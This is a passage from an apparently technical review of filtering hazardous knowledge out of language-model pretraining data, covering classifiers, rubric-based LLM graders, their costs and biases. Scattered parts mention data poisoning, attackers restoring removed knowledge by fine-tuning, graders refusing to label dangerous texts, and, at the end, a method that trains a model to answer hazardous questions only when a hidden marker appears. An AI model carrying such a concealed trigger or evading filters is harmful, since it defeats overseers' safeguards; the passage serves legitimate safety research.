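| 521 million | 1.37 / 0.40 | 3.4 | 2.61 / 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 / 0.44 | 2.9 | 3.04 / 1.01 | 3.0 |

Token removal did about twice as much damage as document filtering to both medicine and biology, so the ratio of medical to biological damage is nearly the same for both methods. This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, because the table compares only one setting of each filter per model size, and Glarou and Jaggi didn't choose those settings to make the damage to medicine equal. A document filter would have to remove much more text to match the token filter on medicine, and stricter filtering usually removes a growing share of neighbouring text. Still, a developer shouldn't expect token removal to spare biology at every setting.

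Medicine also suits this approach unusually well because many of a language model's features respond to medical words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a small model's features might not be varied enough to supply accurate labels for harder subjects.

### What labelling errors do

Their next experiments tested how much bad labels matter. They took the output of their best token classifier, which agreed with the feature-based labels 89% of the time, and flipped a random share $r$ of its decisions. The error rate then becomes

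$$0.11\,(1-r) + 0.89\,r$$

so flipping 5% of the decisions raises it from 11% to about 15%. Filtering got much less effective with the first few flips, while further flips made less and less difference. A developer with a good classifier therefore has more to gain from a small improvement than a developer with a poor one.

Random flips are convenient to test, but real classifiers don't make mistakes at random. If a classifier misses a random 5% of medical documents, a small sample of every topic stays in the data. A classifier trained without any forum posts might catch every journal article but miss every post, and a model could then learn almost everything the forums cover. The experiment can't measure how harmful that kind of error is.

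A weak classifier can still make a useful filter if the developer lowers its threshold. Rathi and Radford reason that a very aggressive filter removes nearly all the unwanted text and most, but not all, of the harmless text that resembles it, and that a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering shifted the trend with model size in that direction, but it also made the models worse in all areas. A developer who filters this aggressively is relying on a larger model to make up the loss. This is riskier for a small neighbouring field, because the filter may leave very little text to learn from.

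The token classifier worked surprisingly well when trained on crude labels. In one test, a language model labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token inherited the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on feature-based labels. In another test, a very small model's probe supplied the labels for training a probe on a larger model. The larger token classifier outperformed the smaller one that had labelled its data, while the larger document classifier did worse than its smaller counterpart. Rathi and Radford don't settle why, but the number of examples may be part of the reason, since each document gives a document classifier one label and a token classifier hundreds.

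### When the filter misses a little

To study missed text in a simpler setting, *Beyond Data Filtering* trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to keep out. It left a known share of the Spanish stories in the data, as if a classifier had missed them. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few percent got through.

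The percentages overstate the problem for a rare hazard. The stories contained so much Spanish that missing 1% of it left around 7 million tokens, and children's stories use simple language. The risk probably depends on the absolute amount of hazardous text that gets through and how much of it a model needs to learn from. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on poisoned training data in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed hazardous text works the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, since their imperfect filters became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. But they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models that can learn from a handful of examples.

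The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44%, which *Beyond Data Filtering* mistakenly attributes to a classifier. The figure is therefore not evidence about the precision of trained classifiers.

As an alternative, the paper proposes keeping the hazardous text in the training data but confining what the model learns from it to a small part of the network. The team reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer. Text labelled as hazardous updates only this reserved part. The team switches the reserved part off for text confidently labelled as harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the team sets the weights in the reserved part to zero, which erases what it learned.

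The method tolerates missed text because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly update that part too. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. This leakage, under 1%, was lower in larger models.

The method reduces general ability. In a trial with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model finished training with English about as good as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training. The loss was smaller in a more realistic test, which removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. That model needed 5% or 6% more computation to learn general knowledge, and the method balanced removing biology against keeping other subjects better than two versions of document filtering did. However,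 the removal was no harder to undo than the stricter filter's, and both models regained their biology after fine-tuning on about 92 million tokens. These are tiny models, and the team measured only how well they predict text.

A developer also gets two models from one training run, the full version before the erasure and the restricted version after it. That could help with material like the middle set that *BioTIER* would keep available to verified scientists, although the full version would then need strong protection against theft.

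Glarou and Jaggi remove the medical documents that the classifier identifies and then, at intervals during pretraining, train the model to get worse at predicting the highest-scoring ones. At a billion parameters, an attacker needed over twenty times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone, though that was still only about 2 million tokens. This method makes false positives more harmful than they are in ordinary filtering, because it may train the model against the contents of a harmless paper as well as withholding it. Missed documents are also a problem, because the model learns from them normally and the suppression counteracts this only if its effect spreads beyond the documents used for it. Glarou and Jaggi didn't vary the quality of their classifier, so the size of either effect is unknown.

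## Language models as graders with a written rubric

A larger language model following written instructions produced the labels for several of these classifiers. A developer can put its hazard definition in a prompt and have a model labelling documents the same day. But grading every document takes a lot of computation, and the labels depend on more than the rubric.

### How a grader labels a document

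The developer writes a prompt that contains the rubric, the document and the required answer format. The model may write out its reasoning before giving a label or a score, which a short program extracts. O'Brien and colleagues labeled web pages using a prompt whose rubric is a list of categories. A page gets the label 1 if it matches any category or is borderline. They instructed the model to give the label without reasoning.

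Small instructions in a prompt like this can change which texts the model labels hazardous. The rule about borderline texts has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Another instruction, to lean towards 1 for technical text about COVID, is based on subject rather than danger. The classifier trained partly on these labels later removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, though WMDP's papers may also have contributed to that mistake.

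Asking for reasoning gives the developer a record of which rule the grader applied, but it doesn't reliably improve the verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five graders several versions of the same rubrics. On a set of medical conversations, verdicts from the official prompt, which requires an explanation first, agreed with physicians' decisions less well than verdicts from a plainer prompt. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the explanation may not be the cause. Asking for a score instead of a label lets the developer choose a threshold afterwards. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a five-point scale made ratings of dialogue modestly more reliable, but a seven-point scale didn't consistently improve them further.

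A developer can have the grader label every document and delete the ones it marks as hazardous. To save computation, the developer can run the grader only on documents flagged by a less compute-intensive tool. The developer can also have the grader label a sample, then use those labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. Rathi and Radford built their document classifier this way, using Claude Sonnet 4's labels for 128,000 documents. The classifier's high F1 score therefore measures how closely it matched Claude's labels, not whether Claude applied the definition of medicine correctly.

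Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, used a language model as a teacher to turn a much longer written definition into a filter. They wanted a corpus with nothing beyond American elementary school level, as the national curriculum standards define it. They first filtered documents by word difficulty. The language model then labelled a sample of the documents, using a prompt that the team had based on the standards and refined with automatic optimisation. The team used these labels to train a fastText classifier and then a ModernBERT classifier. They ran the ModernBERT classifier, which takes fifty times as much computation, on about 266 million documents.

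The filter kept none of the advanced passages and about 35% of the elementary ones in a set of reading materials with known grade levels. The team had used those materials while building the filter, so a separate collection is better evidence. The filter kept 2.48% of the 6,000 advanced passages in that collection, and when the team read them, only three contained concepts that were actually too advanced. The elementary passages it deleted from the first set were longer than those it kept and had a more complex vocabulary, so the filter partly selected for simple language. The labels were also unreliable for mathematical formulas, which are rare in the corpus, so the team used a fixed list of patterns to catch them. Hazardous details are rare too, and a sample of labelled documents might contain very few.

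### What it costs to grade 400 million documents

Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents of 1,200 tokens each, and the rubric takes up 800 tokens in every prompt. The grader produces either a bare label of 5 tokens or 200 tokens of reasoning and a label. The prices are round assumptions: 10 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens for a small model, and 2 dollars and 10 dollars for a large one. If $R$, $L$ and $A$ are the lengths of the rubric, document and answer, one grading costs

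$$c = p_{\text{in}}(R + L) + p_{\text{out}}A$$

| What the model grades | Documents | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, label only | 400 million | $81,000 | $1.6 million |
| Everything, with reasoning | 400 million | $112,000 | $2.4 million |
| The 8.42% that a blocklist flags, with reasoning | 34 million | $9,400 | $202,000 |
| A sample to train a classifier, with reasoning | 75,000 | $21 | $450 |

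For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, about a fifth of what the large model would cost with reasoning. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 gradings by a mixture of large and small models, with a discount for submitting the work in batches. At that rate, 400 million gradings would cost about $730,000. *LittleLearner* estimates that it would cost roughly $46 million to label all of FineWeb-Edu, a larger collection of web text, with one of Google's cheaper models. The size of the collection can't explain all of the difference, but a long prompt or long reasoning would raise the cost of grading each document.

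Prices change quickly, so it helps to compare the computation for grading with the computation for training. A grader with $G$ parameters needs about $2G$ operations per token, and training a model with $M$ parameters takes about $6M$ per token. If the model trains on each document once, the ratio of grading to training, leaving out the answers, is

$$\frac{2G(R+L)}{6ML} = \frac{G}{3M}\left(1 + \frac{R}{L}\right)$$

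With a 70-billion-parameter grader and a 6.9-billion-parameter model, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, grading the whole corpus would take between five and six times as much computation as training the model. The team lists $4.45 \times 10^{19}$ operations for a job called Llama distillation. If that job was labelling 75,000 pages, labelling the whole corpus would have taken nearly eight times as much computation as training.

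For a model a hundred times larger, trained on the same text, the ratio falls to about 6%. A leading developer could therefore grade everything with a mid-sized model, at least for its largest training runs. An academic team usually doesn't have enough compute to do this, which is a good reason to train a smaller model on the grader's labels.

### A strong grader in a weak filter

Chen and colleagues found that the most accurate grader did not clearly make the best filter, so cost still matters. On their synthetic test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a constitution had an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned classifier.

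Scanning the whole corpus with Sonnet would have cost too much, so the small classifier scanned everything. In one version of the filter, the prompted Sonnet served as a second step. The small classifier alone lowered the trained model's accuracy on the WMDP questions, but with Sonnet added, accuracy was slightly higher than with no filter. The slight rise may be noise, since the published accuracies have a margin of 0.4 percentage points, but noise is less likely to explain why accuracy didn't fall.

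The team gave two explanations, that real training documents differ from the synthetic test documents and that a short prompt conveys a definition of harm less well than labelled examples do. The first is plausible because each test document answered a single exam question from WMDP or MMLU, whereas a web page may mention a dangerous subject in passing or contain one important paragraph in a long discussion of something else.

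The experiment shows that the ranking on synthetic documents didn't carry over to filtering. Both explanations predict this, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. If the prompt left out some nuance, the synthetic test must have contained too few documents where it mattered, or Sonnet would not have come first. Both explanations could easily be true.

To tell these explanations apart, the team would need real documents labelled by experts. If Sonnet did worse than the small classifier on those documents but caught up when the prompt included a fuller rubric or some labelled examples, the original prompt would probably be the problem. If Sonnet still did worse whatever the prompt contained, the problem would be how it handles real documents. The small classifier's examples may not have contained expertise that the prompt lacked. They also came from a constitution, by way of a language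 model, so they may be more detailed than the prompt without being any closer to an expert's judgement.

A third possibility is that Sonnet applied its constitution correctly, but WMDP tests some knowledge that the constitution allows. A virology paper can contain the answer to a WMDP question without violating rules about weapons. If Sonnet cleared papers like that, the WMDP score would stay up even if the filter was removing the hazardous text. However, Sonnet flagged most of the direct answers to WMDP questions in the synthetic test, which counts against this explanation. Chen and colleagues also read samples of flagged documents and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. This supports the precision of the flags, but it can't show what Sonnet wrongly cleared.

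### Models built to apply a supplied policy

Some developers have trained models specifically to grade text for safety. The best-known early series is Meta's Llama Guard, which began in 2023. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as typical of models trained on a fixed set of risk categories, which makes them less suited to a developer's own policy. Newer models take a written policy as part of the input, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

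OpenAI released two open-weight models of this type in October 2025, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to reason about a policy supplied by the developer. The company tested them on its own moderation data with several policies at once, and counted a text as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model. On a public moderation set with yes-or-no labels, both new models had an F1 score of 82.9%.

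OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models. This fits the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that examples convey more than a short prompt. The models also take too much computation to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its internal version assesses. The report also warns that the models' written reasoning can include invented policy language. A developer who uses the reasoning to check which rule was applied should compare it with the actual rubric.

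*SafePyramid* is a harder test, with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and three policies for each. In the simplest policies, each rule applies independently of the others. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest policies are written entirely in the terms of an invented framework that no model could have learned in training. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

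| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures understate how well the graders would work as filters. A conversation breaks between five and seven rules on average, and one mistake counts as a failure, while a filter only has to decide whether to remove a text. Newer models may also do better. But the figures fall from left to right, which is a concern for anyone with a detailed rubric. The guild of magicians has an exception for accident reports, and exceptions were the largest source of error for most models on the middle set. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though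 the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

When the rules were independent, a common mistake was to match keywords without checking what the conversation said about them. A document grader with the same weakness would confuse a page that mentions a technique with one that explains it. Based on the last two rows of the table, asking about one rule at a time, together with any related exceptions, may partly fix this. With twenty rules, though, the developer would pay for twenty gradings per document.

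Other teams have worked on speed. *LPG* (2026) reports that graders that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower than those that don't. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that first selects the relevant part of a policy tree and then classifies the text under it. Its accuracy was 93.72% on 7,033 cases, and it took an average of 58 milliseconds per case, or 240 including the selection step. At 240 milliseconds each, 400 million documents would take about three years on one machine, or eleven days on a hundred. However, the model is built to check the actions of AI agents, and web documents are often longer. *AdaGuard* (2026) lists other recent models, including Qwen3Guard, which has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. A developer could use such a label to pick out documents for experts to read.

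### What else affects a verdict

A grader's verdict can change when the rubric is reworded or reordered, even if its meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared scores from an original rubric, the same rubric with its criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase. Scores tended to shift more with methods that put the rubric straight into the prompt than with a method that first converted it into a fixed scoring specification and adjusted the scores afterwards. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics. More detailed instructions can make a grader more consistent, but *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found that they barely improved its ability to tell better texts from worse ones.

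A more serious problem is that a grader may largely ignore the rubric and apply its own standard of what is good or harmful. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the criterion while leaving the text unchanged. The grader's verdict should have reversed too, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. When the researchers kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict reversed 37.7% of the time.

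Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since an answer that never mentions surgery fails both "recommends surgery" and "advises against surgery". The grader also had only 7 billion parameters, and larger models probably follow a rubric more closely. But the results on invented frameworks in *SafePyramid* suggest that leading models also apply rules less reliably when the rules don't match what they learned in training. A hazard rubric will contain some rules like that. For example, if the guild permits full instructions for any trick in its ten books, a grader that treats all such instructions as secret will remove them anyway.

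The public tests provide little evidence of how well graders handle long documents. The longest case in *SafePyramid* has about 5,900 tokens, including the policy. A developer can shorten long documents to save money, but a grader that processes only the first few pages of a thesis will miss the methods in its appendix. If the developer splits the thesis into parts instead, the grader may have to judge a table of quantities without the page that explains what they are for.

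Graders sometimes refuse to grade. In *SafePyramid*, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% for Grok 4.3 to 7.9% for GPT-5.5, and Zhang and colleagues left the refused cases out of the accuracy figures. In a hazard filter, refusals are likely to cluster on the most dangerous texts. If the software treats a missing label as harmless, it will keep those texts in the corpus. Answers that the software can't parse cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In Han and Kim's study, 0.021% of the answers were still unusable after a retry, a rate that would leave 84,000 documents unlabeled in a corpus of 400 million.

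The same prompt can also produce different labels at different times. Han and Kim ran some gradings three times. On news summaries, the disagreement between runs ranged from almost zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had set to avoid random variation, to 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna. A new model version can change many more labels at once, and a company that offers a model online may replace it during a long grading job. With open weights, a developer can keep using the same version. Otherwise, it can regrade a fixed set of documents after each model change and check whether any labels differ.

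### Criteria that change during grading

People's criteria also change as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals build automatic graders for a language model that picked out names from Twitter posts. The participants wrote or approved criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the candidate graders matched their marks. They needed criteria to mark the outputs, but marking the outputs also helped them find out what their criteria were. The researchers call this criteria drift.

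Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier marks.

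A new criterion for an unforeseen kind of document usually brings a hazard filter's rubric closer to the hazard definition. But the rubric may move further from the definition if people start reading an old criterion more loosely, especially if they do so because the tool can't meet the strict reading. A developer should therefore check each revision against both the hazard definition and the grader's results, then relabel the documents graded under the old rule.

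Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. A hazard rubric might settle sooner, since web documents, unlike model outputs, don't change when somebody edits a prompt. But a new corpus can contain kinds of text that nobody has considered, and the study observed only nine people in short sessions on a harmless task, so it is weak evidence about how experts label dangerous material. Marking some examples before choosing criteria is sound practice whether or not the criteria settle. Participants who did this found it useful, and one who skipped this step said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

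Han and Kim tested a way for graders to find the unclear parts of a rubric, using five models from three companies. They split each rubric into clauses, identified the ones on which the models disagreed most, and had another model rewrite them. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other clauses in the same way. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is similar to κ but can also handle ordered scales and missing scores.

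On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the graders (α) by 0.069, while the control rewrites produced almost none of this gain. But agreement with human experts didn't improve (estimated change −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. A developer who edits a hazard rubric until several graders agree may therefore end up with graders that all misread it in the same way, and only a comparison with expert labels would reveal the error.

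Han and Kim cite two works that report more success with other methods. In ResearchRubrics, a 2025 study, adding concrete examples to a rubric helped, but having a language model elaborate the criteria made things worse. CalibratedRubric, a 2026 method, brought results closer to human judgements by dropping the criteria on which graders disagree. Dropping a criterion is reasonable for rating essays or chatbot answers, but in a hazard rubric it could mean that documents covered only by that criterion stay in the training data.

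## Filters that learn a subject instead of a danger

A classifier can also learn a criterion that isn't in the written definition. Nearly all hazardous seed documents about biological weapons concern dangerous microbes, while few of the harmless seed documents do. A classifier that only detects this subject can therefore separate the two sets very well, even though the hazard definition covers only a small part of the subject. On a real corpus, it will remove vaccine research and outbreak news along with the dangerous material.

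The guild of magicians had a similar problem when its classifier learned to recognise manuals. Subject is harder to deal with than genre because it is a legitimate clue. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a corpus of a million are about stage magic, and that 200 of those reveal how an illusion works. Knowing that a document is about magic raises the chance that it is hazardous from 0.02% to 2%, so any good filter will use the subject. But it shouldn't rely on subject alone, because 98% of the documents about magic are harmless.

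### Why ordinary test scores hide it

Suppose the guild has 1,000 hazardous seeds, all about magic, and 1,000 harmless ones, of which only 50 are about magic. The guild compares two tools on test documents collected in the same way. The first tool flags every text about magic. The second also checks whether the text reveals a method, and it misses 5% of the hazardous texts but clears 80% of the harmless ones about magic. Neither tool flags anything on other subjects.

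| | Subject only | Subject and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the test documents | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hazardous documents removed from the corpus | 200 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Harmless documents removed from the corpus | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| Precision on the corpus | 2% | 9% |

The cruder tool scores higher on the test. Only 50 of the 2,000 test documents are harmless texts about magic, so a tool can misclassify all of them with little effect on its score. A larger test set wouldn't help if the guild collected it in the same way.

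A developer can get an early warning that a filter may have learned a subject instead of a danger by running a much simpler tool on the same test. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for probes that detect malicious requests from a language model's activations. A method that used only n-grams, which are short runs of words, performed about as well as the probes. Controlled experiments, some on semantically cleaned data, then indicated that the probes had learned trigger words and typical patterns of instruction rather than harmfulness. A tie like this mainly shows that vocabulary is enough to pass the test. The larger classifier may have learned more, but a developer would need a different test to find out.

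### Testing with matched pairs

One such test uses pairs of documents on the same subject, only one of which is dangerous. The guild could take an article that explains a cabinet illusion and make a copy that leaves out the mechanism. A tool passes if it removes the full article and keeps the copy. If $r$ is its recall, $f_s$ is the share of harmless texts on the subject that it removes, and its errors are independent, the share of pairs it gets right is

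$$r\,(1 - f_s)$$

The tool that accounts for disclosure gets 76% of the pairs right. The tool that detects only the subject has a higher F1 score, but it gets no pairs right because it removes both documents in every pair. Tossing a coin for each document would do better, getting 25% of pairs right on average.

Pairs can also keep the danger the same and change the vocabulary. The guild could rewrite instructions full of trade terms in everyday words without losing any of the method. A tool that detects danger should remove both versions, while one that depends on vocabulary will probably keep the plain version. A developer needs both tests, because a tool that removes everything would pass this one and a tool that depends on technical terms could pass the other.

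The closest public equivalent is the "close-to-boundary" set in *BioTIER*, but its harmless questions are not paired one-to-one with the dangerous prompts and tend to be shorter.

For a real hazard, a developer can make same-subject pairs fairly safely by cutting the dangerous passage out of an existing document. Plain-language pairs are riskier because somebody has to write new hazardous text that more people can follow, so proxy knowledge is a sensible substitute for the real hazard in that test. Neither test can estimate a filter's precision on the corpus, since the pairs don't reflect how common each kind of document is.

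### What the biology filter deleted

O'Brien and colleagues had no matched pairs, but they published two randomly chosen examples of removed documents from each of six sources in the annealing data. The version of their filter that runs the blocklist and then the classifier had deleted all of them.

| Source | Deleted documents |
|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar (scientific papers) | A review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease; a study of RNA in the blood of hepatitis B patients |
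| General web text | A summary of research on rejected lung transplants; a report on oil prices that mentions Covid |
| Wikipedia | An article on a cancelled college basketball tournament; an article on combining antibiotics |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | A question about single-cell RNA data; a question about protecting .NET code from reverse engineering |
| FLAN (practice tasks for models) | A set of French translations, one of which mentions drought monitoring; a summary of an article about Ebola |
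| Camel (science questions with long answers) | A question about proteins and prostate cancer; a question about modifying amoxicillin |

The Crohn's review is a clear example of subject being used as a proxy for danger. It discusses microbes and disease in technical language, as WMDP's papers do, but it is about what causes a bowel condition. The oil report and the basketball article aren't about biology. The basketball article's only connection with disease is that the pandemic ended the tournament, scheduled for March 2020, after one day. The article must have contained two blocklist terms to reach the classifier, so some pandemic vocabulary probably stayed on the list even though the prompt for compiling it excluded such words.

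The .NET question has nothing to do with biology or disease, so it may have been removed because of the low threshold rather than its subject. A document needed a score of only 0.0105 to be deleted, and at that level a classifier will remove some pages for no reason a person would recognise. Raising the threshold might have saved the .NET question, but it would be less likely to save the Crohn's review if the classifier gave that a high score.

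The sample makes the filter's deletions look stranger than they are because it gives every source equal weight. The vast majority of the deleted documents came from Semantic Scholar and general web text, and a typical deletion from Semantic Scholar is a paper on biomedicine, public health or virology. Losing those papers matters more than losing a basketball article if a developer wants its model to be useful in medicine.

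O'Brien and colleagues write that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates", name discussion of Covid as a common cause, and think that most of the StackExchange deletions were mistakes. They were more satisfied with the Camel deletions, most of which removed text containing biology related to the target. They did not measure error rates on the training data itself, because labelling enough of it would be very difficult. They argue that recall is high enough, citing the trained models' WMDP scores, which fell close to the level of guessing. They consider improving precision a tractable engineering problem.

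### Identity words in toxicity detection

Classifiers for abusive comments made the same mistake years earlier, and researchers have measured it much more thoroughly. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the team's test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the chance that a comment containing the word was toxic was

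$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

Treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse would have been right more often than not on this data, but the classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

To measure the problem, the team put a wide range of identity terms into the same set of sentence templates, half of them abusive and half harmless. The resulting 77,000 test sentences work much like matched pairs, because each term appears in the same contexts. The team then added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages to the training data. They chose passages containing the terms most over-represented in toxic comments, and also balanced them by length because toxic comments tended to be short. For a control model, they added 4,620 random passages instead.

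The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The last column, calculated from the published totals, shows how much the false alarm rate varied between identity terms.

| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | Variation in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 100% |
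| With random passages added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 105% |
| With chosen passages added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 71% |

The three models score almost the same on the ordinary test, although one of them is considerably fairer. Random harmless text did not reduce the bias, so random web pages probably wouldn't reduce a hazard filter's bias either. The chosen passages helped, but more than two thirds of the variation remained. The method also requires someone to know which words cause the bias. A biosecurity team would think of virus names but might not think of postponed sporting events.

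Dixon and colleagues also showed how a test within one group can mislead. In a simulated example, a model gave higher scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic and harmless alike. The AUC within each group of comments was 0.93, because toxic comments still usually scored higher than harmless ones, but it fell to 0.79 when the groups were mixed. A hazard classifier could likewise rank virology papers correctly by danger while scoring nearly all of them above the threshold, and a developer that checked only the ranking within virology would miss the problem.

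Template sentences are artificial, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents a large test set of real comments marked for references to identity. Its measures, which don't depend on a threshold, could detect subtler biases in public models.

The bias also affects language models that developers steer with such labels. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used several methods to reduce toxic output from the language model GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger settings widened such gaps. With another method, the model went from about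 three times worse on African American English than on White-aligned English to almost 400 times worse.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled data. Many abusive comments are aimed at minorities, and annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Both causes have close counterparts in hazard filtering. WMDP's papers concentrate on certain viruses, and a labeller without training in biology may find any paper about those viruses alarming. Xu and colleagues tested methods that act on a finished model, but *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a similar effect from filtering the training text by toxicity score. The filtered model lost more of its ability to predict African American English than to predict White-aligned English.

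The remedies were only partly successful. Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation, which costs more, and training methods that tolerate biased data, which they say are still far from perfect.

### The case for a broad filter

A developer might accept all these errors and remove the whole subject if a missed document could contribute to a catastrophe and a wrongly deleted one would make a model slightly worse at immunology. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and their models' general test scores hardly changed. Chen and colleagues also report that useful abilities survived.

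Developers can also replace what they remove. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps in the annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, which should limit the damage to the model's general knowledge of biology. However, the replacements depend on the same classifier, including its mistakes. If it flags virology as dangerous, the new documents will contain plenty of cell biology but very little virology.

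The evidence from general tests is weaker than it looks, because most of them are unrelated to the deleted subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested everyday physical reasoning, choosing a plausible continuation, and predicting a passage's last word. They also used two parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test. One part covers 53 of its 57 topics and excludes all biology, while the other covers high-school and college biology. Both leave out virology and medical genetics, which the team thought overlapped too much with WMDP.

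That is a reasonable decision for a study of whether filtering works, but none of the study's general tests would detect a loss of virology knowledge. Only WMDP would, and a lower score on WMDP counts as a success. Rathi and Radford included MMLU's virology questions in the medical knowledge they wanted to remove, so a lower score on those questions also counted as a success.

Adding the virology questions back would help only a little. There are 166 of them, so a model that gets half right has a standard error of almost four percentage points, and a five-point loss could easily be chance. Multiple-choice questions also seem poor at detecting such losses. Filtering out medical text made Rathi and Radford's models noticeably worse at predicting biology papers but barely affected their answers to MMLU's biology questions.

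WMDP scores have a related weakness. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on versions of the WMDP papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, hoping the misinformation would displace real knowledge. Fine-tuning on these papers often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores instead. The team suspects that biology-related text, even when wrong, helped the models use shortcuts in the test. If so, WMDP scores may fall after filtering partly because the models are less familiar with the subject, rather than because they lack particular dangerous facts.

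Direct tests detect the loss of a whole subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measured how well models ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viruses. Both improved equally on other proteins.

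As in the study's tests of sequence prediction, retroviruses accounted for most of the loss. In the largest model, the correlation dropped by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza A, the study's narrowest category. The influenza figure comes from nine sets of measurements, but removing a subject evidently doesn't guarantee a large effect on its most dangerous part.

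The serious harm a missed hazard could cause is a good reason to use a broader filter only if that filter catches more hazards. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, deleting nearly twice as many annealing documents lowered the proxy score by only another half a percentage point. A developer that still prefers the broader filter should test the model directly on neighbouring subjects and publish what knowledge it has lost.

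### Marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose keeping the hazardous text and labelling it. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished model on WMDP's biology papers, with a special marker before each sentence that scores as hazardous. It then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company running the model never inserts the marker for ordinary users, so the model refuses their hazardous questions.

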